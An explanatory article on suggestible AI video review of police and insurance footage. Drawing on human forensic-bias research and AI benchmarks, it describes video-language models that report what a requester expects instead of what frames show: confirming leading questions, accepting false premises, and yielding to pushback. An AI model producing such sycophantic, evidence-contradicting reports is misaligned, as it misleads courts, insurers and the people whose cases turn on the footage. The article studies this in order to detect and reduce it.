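# Suggestible AI in the review of video evidence for legal and insurance decisions

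## What AI video review is and how a requester's expectation gets into it

AI video review is the use of an AI model to examine a recording and describe what it shows. The usual tool is a video-language model, which takes a written request and frames from a video, sometimes with the sound, and answers in text. Police forces, lawyers and insurers are starting to use these models on footage that may determine the outcome of a charge, a complaint or a claim. The requester, the person or organization that asks for the review, often has an account of events in mind before the review starts.

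The footage comes from several kinds of camera. A body-worn camera on an officer's chest records sound and whatever is in front of the officer, from an angle that changes as the officer moves. Fixed surveillance cameras record one view of a street, shop or car park, often without sound. Dashcams record the road before and during a collision. Claimants film a damaged car or a flooded room on their phones and send the video to their insurer.

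Police record more footage than anyone can watch. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, cite a year-long London trial in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings, totaling 12,212 hours. They add that people review police footage selectively, in response to complaints or incidents. Someone who requests a review therefore generally has a reason for asking, and tends to expect a particular answer because of it.

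The answer a requester hopes for depends on their job. Axios' *AI helps defense attorneys sift through police body cam videos* describes defence lawyers who search transcripts for phrases such as "hands up" and compare the results with police reports, looking for discrepancies. In MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?*, a Pennsylvania police chief said he wanted to find his officers "doing something right". A prosecutor may hope for footage that supports an officer's testimony, and a claims handler may hope for a reason to pay quickly or to refuse. People can have these hopes in good faith. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020) uses the term "role effects" for the way scientists in an adversarial system come to identify with the prosecution or defence team without noticing.

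### An invented clip

The following example is invented. A body-worn camera records 40 seconds of a stop at night, and the picture is dark. At 0:22 the right hand of the man facing the officer leaves the frame, and at 0:24 it comes back. During those two seconds an officer says "he's reaching". The recording does not show what the hand did while it was out of view.

A neutral request asks what the footage shows without implying an answer, as in "Describe what each person's hands do, with times." A leading request states or implies the answer the requester expects, as in "Confirm that the subject reached for his waistband."

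A report that keeps to the evidence has the same content in both cases: the right hand leaves the frame at 0:22 and returns at 0:24, an officer says "he's reaching", and the recording does not show where the hand went. If the second requester instead receives "the subject reached for his waistband at 0:22", the AI has filled the gap in the footage with the requester's own words. The man may have reached for his waistband, but the recording cannot show whether he did.

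### From recording to written answer

Review begins by discarding most of the video's frames. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default. A camera that runs at 30 frames per second captures 1,200 frames of the invented clip, but the model receives about 40 of them, including about two from the gap. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate, and a half-second hand movement can fall entirely between two sampled frames. Users can also change the rate. At half a frame per second, one of the documented settings, the model would receive a single frame from the gap.

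The frames then become tokens, the units that a language model processes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how one widely available family of models does this. A vision encoder extracts features from each image, and a small network called the merger compresses every two-by-two block of features into one token of the kind the language model uses for words. A written timestamp before each group of frames lets the model attach times to events. In Gemini, a frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution, and each second of sound adds 32. At low resolution the whole invented clip takes about 3,900 tokens, including 132 for the frames that show the gap.

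The written request joins the same sequence, and Google advises putting it after the video. From there the language model generates its answer one token at a time. If $V$ stands for the video tokens, $R$ for the request with any notes attached to it, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the successive tokens of the answer $y$, the probability of a given answer is

$$P(y \mid V, R) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid V, R, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

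Both $V$ and $R$ appear in every factor. The process has no step that determines what the frames show before the question is taken into account, unless someone adds one. When the frames are dark or the hand is missing from them, $V$ provides little information about the disputed point, so the words in $R$ can influence the answer more.

Many products sold for body-camera review never process the images. MIT Technology Review describes programs that transcribe the audio, clean up the transcript and search it for keywords and patterns. The co-founder of one vendor, Truleo, told the magazine that its software never analyses video. As late as November 2026, Mustafa and Husain found that the AI tools researchers had studied in police work used only the audio track. R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* counts this as an advantage because visual cues might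 introduce bias. That reasoning is fair when the task is to judge an officer's tone or language, but it fails for the invented clip, whose transcript includes the words "he's reaching" without showing the hand. Software that reads only the transcript cannot check the officer's interpretation against the images, however neutrally the requester asks.

Tools that do analyze the images are at an earlier stage. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with the police department of Rochester, New York, which was not yet in daily use. It cuts each recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds, and gives the model 30 frames and the raw sound from each window together. The invented clip would make two windows, with the gap inside the first. On the first pass, the model works without a question and fills in a standard record that includes a description,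 a transcript and flags, such as one for hands that are not visible. When a reviewer later asks a question, the system finds likely windows and runs the model on them again "with the question in focus", because a record made without a question may omit what the reviewer wants to know. A leading request can therefore affect the second pass but not the record from the first.

In a newer design, the request also influences the sampling. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model takes a "goal-directed role" in choosing which parts of a video to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, sound or transcript. This uses up to 88% fewer tokens. It could help a good deal with the invented clip, since the model could load the two seconds around the gap at a higher frame rate. But a request to confirm a reach can also determine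 which frames the model gets, and these may leave out the seconds before 0:22, which might explain the movement.

### Where the expectation enters

A requester can first influence the review by choosing the clip. Gemini's standard mode accepts a start and an end time. If the requester starts the invented clip at 0:21, the model receives the part with the missing hand and the officer's words, but not the preceding 20 seconds, in which the officer may have asked the man for his licence. Even a neutral question then gets an answer based on a partial record. People were selecting footage this way long before AI. MIT Technology Review reported that when police departments do release footage to the public, they often edit it selectively.

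Requesters can also attach case notes, such as an incident report, a claim form or a list of earlier convictions. Some notes help. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a test that separates the useful ones from the rest. Let $E$ be the observations, $H$ and $A$ the two competing accounts, and $CI$ the contextual information. The information is task-irrelevant if

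$$p(E \mid H) = p(E \mid H, CI) \quad \text{and} \quad p(E \mid A) = p(E \mid A, CI),$$

that is, if it leaves the probability of the observations unchanged under either account. Knowing that the camera hung low and to one side is relevant to the invented clip, because it changes how often a hand would drop out of frame whatever the man was doing. A previous conviction for carrying a gun is irrelevant in this sense. It may change how likely a reader thinks a reach was, but the frames would look the same with or without it.

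Contextual bias occurs when such information changes the examiner's judgment anyway, and *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* defines it in almost those terms. The Forensic Science Regulator gives the example of a scientist who knows that the suspect has already confessed.

Notes may influence a model more than the requester's own stated opinion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models factual multiple-choice questions and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed the claim to an apparently credible outside source than when it presented the claim as the user's own belief. The questions were text only. If the same pattern holds for video review, an officer's opinion will influence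 the model more in an attached incident report than in a chat message.

The wording of a question can also lead the model, even without an obvious phrase like "confirm that". *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that asking for the colour of a bicycle assumes there is a bicycle, whereas a request to describe what is visible assumes no particular object. Similarly, asking "Which hand did he use to reach?" about the invented clip assumes that he reached. The case studies in *PVFH-Bench* (2026) show how such assumptions affect a model's written reasoning. In one, the model first describes an object as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treats it as the magazine mentioned in the question and gives its position. In the other, the model notes that the licence plate it was asked about is absent, considers nearby signs as substitutes and still picks left or right.

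In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) recommends asking human witnesses who view footage whether they can identify "anyone" rather than whether they can identify "person X". The same remedy fits AI video review.

General descriptions leave things out, so requesters sometimes have reason to ask specific questions. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), working with researchers from the camera maker Axon, had one model summarise 60-second police clips and another generate specific follow-up questions about them. With questions from Gemini, the share of important events in the final caption rose from 0.51 to 0.62. In one clip, a question about whether other officers were present changed an account of a single officer into an account of several. In another, the questions led to a longer caption with more detail but also more mistakes, and it inferred from speech that police had found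 a weapon on or near a man "though it remains unseen". The neutral request in the invented example tries to get the benefit of a specific question by directing the model to the hands, which are the subject of the dispute, without assuming anything about what they did.

A requester who dislikes the first answer can push back. Gemini keeps the video available across the turns of a conversation, so the requester can just type "Look again, the officer clearly saw him reach." This is the classic setting for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Shapira and colleagues stress that the user's belief can be explicit or implied by framing and tone, and that it can come in the opening request as well as in a later challenge. They also doubt that a wish for the user's approval explains much of the effect, because the user's false belief moved the answers by about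 the same amount when they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. Stating in the request that the report will go to a neutral auditor would therefore probably not help much. Pushback can also be legitimate. "Check 0:22 to 0:24 again at ten frames a second" gives the model more to work with than "are you sure?", which adds no information about the hand.

Repeating a request can produce the report a requester expects, even without pressure on the model. Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a neutral request about the invented clip produces a report of a reach in 10% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such report is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, after five runs and about 88% after twenty.

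Finally, the requester's expectation can enter through the choice of which of those runs to keep. If the requester keeps the one report that mentions a reach and discards the others, the case file will support the requester's view even though the model showed no sycophancy. Keita and colleagues' system records every question and answer in a log where later changes can be detected. Such a log exposes this selection only if someone other than the requester can read all of it.

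### Suggested errors and ordinary errors

Models also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with anyone's expectations. In the invented clip, a model might confuse the man's right hand with his left because the picture is dark. It would make this ordinary error whether the officer or the defence lawyer asked. A suggested error depends on what the requester expects. When the officer asks the model to confirm that the man reached, it does so, and when the defence lawyer asks it to confirm that he kept his hands still, it confirms that from the same 40 frames.

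Dror makes a similar distinction between random noise and systematic bias, although the two distinctions do not match exactly. For example, a model that misreads dark sleeves every time is making an error that is both systematic and ordinary.

Suggestibility is how far a report moves with what the requester implies while the footage stays the same. For the invented clip one could write it as

$$P(\text{reach reported} \mid V, \text{leading}) - P(\text{reach reported} \mid V, \text{neutral}).$$

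Suppose a video shows no reach. A model that reports one in 30% of runs, whether the request is neutral or suggests a reach, is unreliable but not suggestible. A model that reports one in 10% of runs after a neutral request and 60% after a suggestive request is suggestible, but it would look like the better model in a test that used only neutral requests.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, separated the two kinds of error on still photographs. They asked models whether each image contained three objects: one that was present, one that was absent and unrelated to the scene, and one that was absent but plausible, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. A fourth question assumed the plausible object was there and asked about a detail, such as the logo on the cap. On one set of images, the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly for 92.5% of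 the present objects, 97.9% of the unrelated ones and 86.8% of the plausible ones, but it rejected the false premise in the fourth question only 59.3% of the time. The last two figures imply that, for at least 27% of the images, the model correctly denied that the object was there when asked directly but failed to reject the premise that it was. The comparison is imperfect because the fourth question also differs in form from a yes-or-no question, and the models in the study were small.

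A suggested answer can happen to be true. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. The same standard suits evidence. If the man in the invented clip did reach for his waistband, but the model would have confirmed a reach either way, its answer gives the court or the insurer nothing beyond the officer's word.

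## How expectation changes what human examiners and viewers report

People who examine evidence are also suggestible, and psychologists were measuring this well before AI models could describe a video. They usually keep the evidence the same and change what the examiner knows about the case.

### Fingerprints and DNA

In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave working fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had already judged in real cases. The examiners did not know they had seen the prints before. For some pairs, they were also told that the suspect had confessed, which suggests a match, or had a verified alibi, which suggests the opposite. Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after receiving such information.

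Comparing examiners with their own past decisions rules out differences in skill or training, but not plain inconsistency. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, treated reliability separately from bias. Their six examiners all had more than five years' experience and had consistently passed their proficiency tests, yet they agreed with their earlier conclusions only 89% of the time. If examiners reverse about one decision in nine anyway, a good part of the 17% could have occurred without any story. With so few examiners, the rest amounts to a small number of decisions.

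Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used a much blunter cue. They told five fingerprint experts that a pair of prints was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In fact, each expert was looking at a pair that he or she had previously declared a match. The British Psychological Society reported that three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one again declared a match. It is striking that four of the five changed their answers, but telling them that the FBI had wrongly matched the prints came close to supplying the answer.

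Analysts have to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA, even though DNA evidence has a reputation for objectivity. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied one such sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One assailant had named other men in return for a lesser sentence, and state law required corroboration before a court could use his testimony. The analysts in the case concluded that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian then gave the same data, without the details of the case, to 17 analysts from an accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original finding.

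This comparison is less secure than it looks, because nobody assigned analysts at random to hear about the plea bargain. The original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, such as the guidelines they followed. Analysts also disagree a great deal even without background information about the case. The 17 all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines and still gave three different answers. Dror and Hampikian also cite an exercise in which laboratories received identical mixture data and produced match statistics ranging from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in $10^{15}$. The study establishes that DNA mixtures leave plenty of room for expectation to affect the interpretation. The plea bargain plausibly changed the result, but Dror and Hampikian say only that it may have.

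Researchers have found similar effects in many other fields. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) quote in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed effects of confirmation bias. Stewart and Kukucka mention toxicology, anthropology, bloodstain patterns and digital forensics. Digital forensics is probably the closest to video review, since someone searching a seized computer also has to choose where to look. A count of positive studies doesn't measure the size of the effect or account for unpublished null results, but it makes it hard to attribute the finding to a single laboratory or type of evidence.

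### Experts who know which side hired them

A client can influence an expert without giving any account of the case. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had.

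*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent predators, in exchange for paid consultation. This gave the experts good reason to believe they were working for one side. Each then scored four genuine cases on two standard risk instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was much larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgment, according to the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

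This experiment is the closest human parallel to a requester with a preferred conclusion, because the files stayed the same and only the supposed client changed. The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, which rules out the usual explanation for partisan experts, that lawyers shop around for people who already agree with them. The experiment can't separate the effects of loyalty to a team, the hope of more work, and knowing which answer the client would like. A risk score is also a prediction about a person, so the size of the gap may not transfer to descriptions of what happens in a recording.

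### The Brandon Mayfield case

A famous FBI fingerprint error shows how expectation can affect trained examiners in a real laboratory, even when a second examiner checks the first. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the chronology. After the Madrid commuter train attack of March 11, 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. A computer search returned several candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and on March 19 the FBI Laboratory identified the print as his. The FBI arrested him on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) add that an examiner on Mayfield's own defence team had agreed with the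 FBI, and that the government later apologised and paid him two million dollars.

The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* describes how the first examiner changed his reading of the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. He had already marked seven ridge details in the Madrid print for the computer search. He then changed five of them, four in type and one in position, and each change brought his reading closer to Mayfield's print. Comparison with Daoud's prints later showed that four of the five original readings had been right.

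The examiner also found details that weren't there. Ten points in the Madrid print did resemble Mayfield's, an extremely unusual coincidence. He then charted five more in blurred or ambiguous places, and none of them matches anything in Daoud's prints. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiner had used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the unclear one showed.

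The FBI did not require examiners to record what they saw before making a comparison. Investigators could trace the changes only because the computer search had preserved the first seven readings. Few real cases provide better evidence of an examiner's readings before and after a comparison.

The second examiner and the unit chief both knew the first examiner's conclusion when they reviewed the match. The chief told the Inspector General that he had not had to settle any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were careful, or that verification caught very little.

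The Inspector General found that the laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it made the identification. The first distortion therefore came from the candidate print. In the following weeks, the examiners learned that he was a Muslim and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. These facts probably contributed to their failure to reconsider when the Spanish police questioned the match in April. The unit chief admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman". Accounts of the case often give Mayfield's religion too early a role. For example, a report on fingerprint analysis by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS (2017)) states that the fact that he was a Muslim improperly influenced the examiners.

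In video review, the requester's description of an event can influence the reviewer as Mayfield's print influenced the fingerprint examiners. A person who has read that the man in the invented clip reached for his waistband will know to look for that movement in the dark frames, and may mistake a shadow for it.

### People watching video

People tend to trust camera footage. In a small pilot survey for *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (Sauerland, Krix and colleagues, 2023), 22 participants rated its reliability at 7.9 out of 10 on average, close to the 8.2 they gave DNA.

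In two experiments reported in *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) had participants watch body-camera footage, read an officer's report that contained misleading information, or do both, and then answer questions about the incident. Jones described an example to The Appeal for *New Study Finds Body Cameras Aren't Objective Witnesses*. An officer repeatedly strikes a civilian with a baton, and the civilian does not appear to do anything violent. The report claims that the civilian had elbowed the officer and was carrying a knife, which the video doesn't show. Viewers relied on the report to make sense of what they saw.

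Crozier told Discover, in *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled*, that it was still unclear whether such a report could make people falsely remember seeing the knife. It may be reasonable for someone writing up a recording to believe an officer who says there was a knife, but it's wrong to write that the footage shows one.

Footage can also influence what officers report. Anderson (2025) notes that some officers want to watch their body-camera recordings before they write, because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. If they watch first, agreement between the report and the recording is weaker confirmation than it looks.

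Identifying a face from a surveillance camera is hard even without misleading information. Curley and colleagues cite an experiment in which people compared CCTV footage with a suspect in the same room; 22% missed a true match and 17% matched the wrong person. Stewart and Kukucka added misleading details to a similar task. Their 149 participants, American adults recruited online, compared a robber's face from a real surveillance image with three candidates, all presumably innocent, that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly described one candidate as having a record of similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third as having served in the Coast Guard.

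Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal record, 26.2% chose the prisoner, and 22.6% chose the Coast Guard veteran. If the details had made no difference, each man would have received about a third of the choices. The other 65 participants correctly said that none of the three was the robber. In the whole sample, 43 people, or 29%, wrongly identified the man with the criminal record.

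The evidence that the details changed how similar the faces *looked* is weaker. The overall effect on similarity ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). On a seven-point scale, the man with the record averaged 3.53 and the veteran 3.14, a significant difference by itself (p = 0.028). Participants may have seen the faces differently, or they may have seen the same resemblance but required less of it when the man had a record. Most of them also did badly on a memory check on the candidates' details. Stewart and Kukucka think inattention may explain why the prison alibi didn't protect the man who had it, even though it should have cleared him completely.

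Curley and colleagues showed 195 people 36 video clips, each about five seconds long, of someone walking down a corridor. Before judging whether a face matched the person in the clip, participants sometimes read that somebody with exceptional face-recognition skills had already called it a match or a non-match. When the face did belong to the person in the clip, being told that it matched made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. People who follow hints would be expected to show the same pattern, so this doesn't show that participants recognised the face any better. Their own face-recognition ability made no difference to the effect, but only one of them scored high enough to count as a "super-recognizer", so the study can't settle whether specialists would resist such hints.

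Viewers also bring their own expectations. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court relied on a police video of a car chase to conclude that no reasonable juror could doubt the danger posed by the fleeing driver, whose car an officer had deliberately rammed. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most saw it much as the Court had, but perceptions of the risk depended heavily on viewers' cultural worldviews, as the Cultural Cognition Project stresses in its summary of the paper. The blog post *More on Scott v. Harris* continued a dispute with the three researchers about how well their questions tested what the Court had said about the chase. That dispute affects the legal conclusion more than the finding that viewers disagreed.

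Sommers, in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, found a similar pattern among mock jurors, whose attitudes to the police affected what they saw in real police footage. Video was not clearly better than testimony at reducing their influence. Neither result is suggestibility in the sense used here, because the viewers varied and the request did not. But both show that a recording can leave room for interpretation even when it looks decisive. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2018), in *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, found that viewers recognise bias in how other people watch such footage but not in how they watch it themselves.

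Camera position can affect viewers' judgments even when nobody suggests a conclusion to them. The Appeal points out that a camera on an officer's chest or shoulder films people from below, which makes them look taller and possibly more threatening. It also leaves the officer out of the frame. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which viewers judged an officer's intentions less harshly from body-camera footage than from dashcam footage, which showed the officer's body. In one experiment, 250 participants watched real police videos, two of which showed an officer shooting a suspect. A reviewer who receives only the body-camera recording may therefore start with a more favourable view of the officer, even if the request is neutral.

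Hearing about a video can change testimony. In the main experiment by Sauerland and colleagues, 109 participants each worked in a room with a second person who was secretly part of the study. When the experimenter's phone went missing, all the participants confirmed that the other person had never left. Days later, some heard that a camera had recorded that person entering the room where the phone had been, or that a witness had identified that person. Only 47% of them still supported the alibi in writing, compared with 81% of those who heard of no new evidence, but spoken support did not differ significantly.

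Part of that change is reasonable, because a partition had blocked the participants' view of the door and a recording should have made them less sure. But a false report that a person appears on camera could make that person lose an honest witness, and a court would see two pieces of evidence against them that both came from one mistake. The study excluded many participants, including 69 who did not believe the cover story, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

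### Why ambiguity enlarges the effect

Context biases people's judgments most when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite experiments in which it had more influence on judgments of difficult fingerprints than easy ones, distorted or incomplete bite marks than pristine ones, and inconclusive polygraph charts than conclusive ones. The National Institute of Justice (2006) describes a similar result from Dror's work, in which emotional context made people more likely to call ambiguous prints a match but had no such effect when the prints clearly differed.

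A little probability explains much of this. In the earlier notation, a viewer who correctly combines the observations $E$ with task-irrelevant information $CI$ ends up with these odds between the competing accounts $H$ and $A$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E, CI)}{P(A \mid E, CI)} = \frac{p(E \mid H)}{p(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H \mid CI)}{P(A \mid CI)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is what the footage contributes, and the second is what the viewer believed before watching. Suppose a viewer starts with even odds that the man in the invented clip reached for his waistband, and the officer's account raises them to four to one. If the footage is equally probable whether or not he reached, the account raises the viewer's final probability of a reach from 50% to 80%. If the footage shows the hand clearly enough to be 1,000 times more probable without a reach, the account raises that probability only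 from 0.1% to 0.4%.

A viewer can rationally combine the officer's account with the footage to work out what probably happened. But it is an error to report the combined belief as what the footage shows, because the court or the insurer already has the officer's account and will count it twice.

The calculation assumes that expectation doesn't change how the viewer reads the footage, but it did change how the Mayfield examiner read the print. A blurred ridge can pass for an ending or a fork, so his expectation changed the first fraction as well as the second. AAAS adds that fingerprint examiners have no objective standard for deciding what to report, and the same is true of someone deciding whether a dark shape is a hand. Disputed clips are also more likely to be unclear, so the average effect across all footage probably understates the effect on the cases that reach a reviewer.

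### How well the findings hold up

The best-known studies of working examiners are tiny, with five, six and 17 participants. The larger face and body-camera studies mostly tested members of the public. Murrie and colleagues' experiment is the main exception among those described here. It tested 108 practising experts, but they scored risk rather than examining physical evidence.

The effect of a hint can also depend on its direction and on the examiner. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, examiners who knew that a colleague had called a print unsuitable for identification were more likely to call it unsuitable themselves. Knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect. The context pushed examiners toward caution, and it had less influence on those with a professional certification.

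An online task with invented suspects may not reflect casework, and the artificial setting could distort the results in either direction. It could make the effects too large, because participants with nothing at stake may be careless, and Stewart and Kukucka note some evidence that professional facial examiners make more conservative decisions than novices. But Dror and Hampikian argue that a contrived story has less influence than one an examiner believes, which would make laboratory effects too small. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one direct comparison of experts and novices, in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene.

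*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes a different objection from some forensic practitioners, who argue that context helps them reach the right answer. This objection is about whether context improves their judgments and doesn't dispute that context changes them.

Together, the studies strongly support the conclusion that irrelevant information can change what a trained person reports about unclear evidence. They are much less useful for predicting how often this will happen in a particular police unit or insurance office, because the estimates come from very different tasks and small groups of professionals.

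### What plausibly carries over to AI

According to AAAS, the US president's science advisers took the view in a 2016 report that automated fingerprint systems apply their criteria consistently and are not subject to cognitive bias. That is plausible for a program that compares two prints and receives no information about the suspect's confession. But a video-language model can receive that information in the request or the case notes.

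The findings most likely to carry over to AI models are those in which information alone changes what a reviewer reports, even if the reviewer doesn't want a particular result. After reading a written account, a reviewer can report a knife that isn't in the footage, and seeing a proposed answer can change how someone reads a blurred detail. A model that has learned which descriptions usually go together could make both mistakes, especially with unclear footage. Researchers have to test each model to learn whether and how often it makes them, because the human percentages can't be used to predict this.

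Other findings depend on human motives. The FBI examiners had a professional reputation to protect, and a verifier who disagreed with a colleague would have forced a supervisor to decide which of them was wrong. Murrie and colleagues' experts may have hoped for more work from the side that was paying them. These motives are hard to attribute to a model, but a request that mentions the prosecution still indicates which answer would be welcome, and that alone might change the model's report. The experiment with human experts can't show how much of the effect of being hired by one side would remain without the loyalty and the money.

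Two jurors can see the same chase differently because they have different values, but two people who use the same model are exposed to the same leanings from its training. Such a leaning would cause ordinary errors rather than errors suggested by the requester. The people who design and configure the system also have their own motives. *Producing and interpreting body-worn video* (2026), a policy brief, warns that new recording technology may move decisions about footage from frontline officers into system design or automated processes, where they could be harder to see.

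A video model is easier to study than a person in that anyone with access to it can start a new session, leave out the officer's account and run the same clip again. The FBI examiner could not look at the Madrid print again as though he had never seen Mayfield's.

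## How accurately AI models read real police and surveillance footage

The less reliably a model reads footage after a neutral request, the more room a leading request has to change its answer.

### Recognising police actions

In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a test from public body-camera recordings and labelled the events in them second by second. The recordings total 185 hours and come from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention.

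Researchers tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, on one-minute clips. Accuracy ranged from 11% for the worst to about 77% for the best. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on high-risk actions such as "Weapon Out". The researchers think one reason is that models learn mostly from staged, well-lit video, whereas body-camera footage is grainy and fast-moving. They did not test the specialised products that police departments buy, which could be more or less accurate.

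Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for real use. To illustrate, suppose that officers draw a weapon in 2% of clips, and that a model reports a weapon in 90% of those clips and in 5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but only 27% of its weapon reports are correct, because clips without a weapon are so much more common. A weapon report still has some value as evidence, because it is 18 times as likely if there is a weapon as if there isn't. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. An accuracy score alone does not show the likelihood ratio or the percentage of weapon reports that are correct.

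### Describing a whole encounter

Courts and insurers usually need an account of what happened, which is harder to produce than a label. Mustafa and Husain tested this on UKBWV-27, a set of 27 body-camera recordings from 16 UK police forces, totalling 118 minutes. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, so severe and high-profile incidents are over-represented.

Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as Taser use or handcuffing, with start and end times. It also had to transcribe the speech and attribute each utterance to an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The researchers built one system by combining a video-description network, an audio model and GPT-5. The other three used general models from 2026, and GPT-5 standardised their event labels.

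| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances without the correct speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' combination | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

Event F1 measures how well a system's list of events matches a reference list. Two events match if they have the same type and overlap enough in time: the time they share, divided by the total time they cover together, must be at least 0.3. If the reference list puts a struggle at 10 to 20 seconds and the system puts it at 14 to 26, they share 6 seconds out of 16, or 0.375, which is enough. With $M$ matches, $P$ events reported by the system and $N$ events in the reference list,

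$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{P+N}.$$

The table shows scores multiplied by 100. For example, if the reference list has 100 events and a system reports 100 and scores 63, it has matched 63 events, missed 37, and reported 37 that match nothing on the list.

An unsupported event is one that nobody can see or hear in the recording. It may still have happened. In the invented clip, for example, someone might have reached during the gap.

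The leading system got few words wrong but failed to identify the correct speaker for more than a quarter of utterances, counting any it left out. A transcript can have every word right and still be badly wrong if it attributes an officer's threat to the suspect. Gupta and colleagues also had difficulty identifying speakers in Chicago footage, where the officer wearing the camera is out of view and an off-camera voice could be that officer's or someone else's.

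Every system scored lower on difficult recordings. The leading system's event F1 was 68.3 on recordings under two minutes and 53.0 on those over five. It was 49.7 on the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise. These groups are too small for precise comparisons.

The reference list also has a weakness because nobody first labelled the raw footage independently. Instead, two AI models, neither of them among those tested, drafted the event labels, and two people corrected the drafts against the recordings. Mustafa and Husain don't report how many events the reviewers added or changed. Reviewers who start from a draft may accept its interpretation of a struggle or overlook an event it omits, much as the second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case started from a colleague's conclusion. A tested system's score will be too high if it tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting models,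 and too low if it correctly reports an event that the reviewers missed.

The unsupported-event rate doesn't depend on that list. Another AI model checked each reported event against the recording, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 96 of 100 sampled events. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that the annotators had classed as unsupported, but the sample is so small that the true rate of this mistake could be nearly one in five. The rule was also strict, since events with only partial support counted as unsupported. The 13.6% rate is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for these recordings. It may not apply to routine police footage, and the models' training data may have included news coverage of the incidents.

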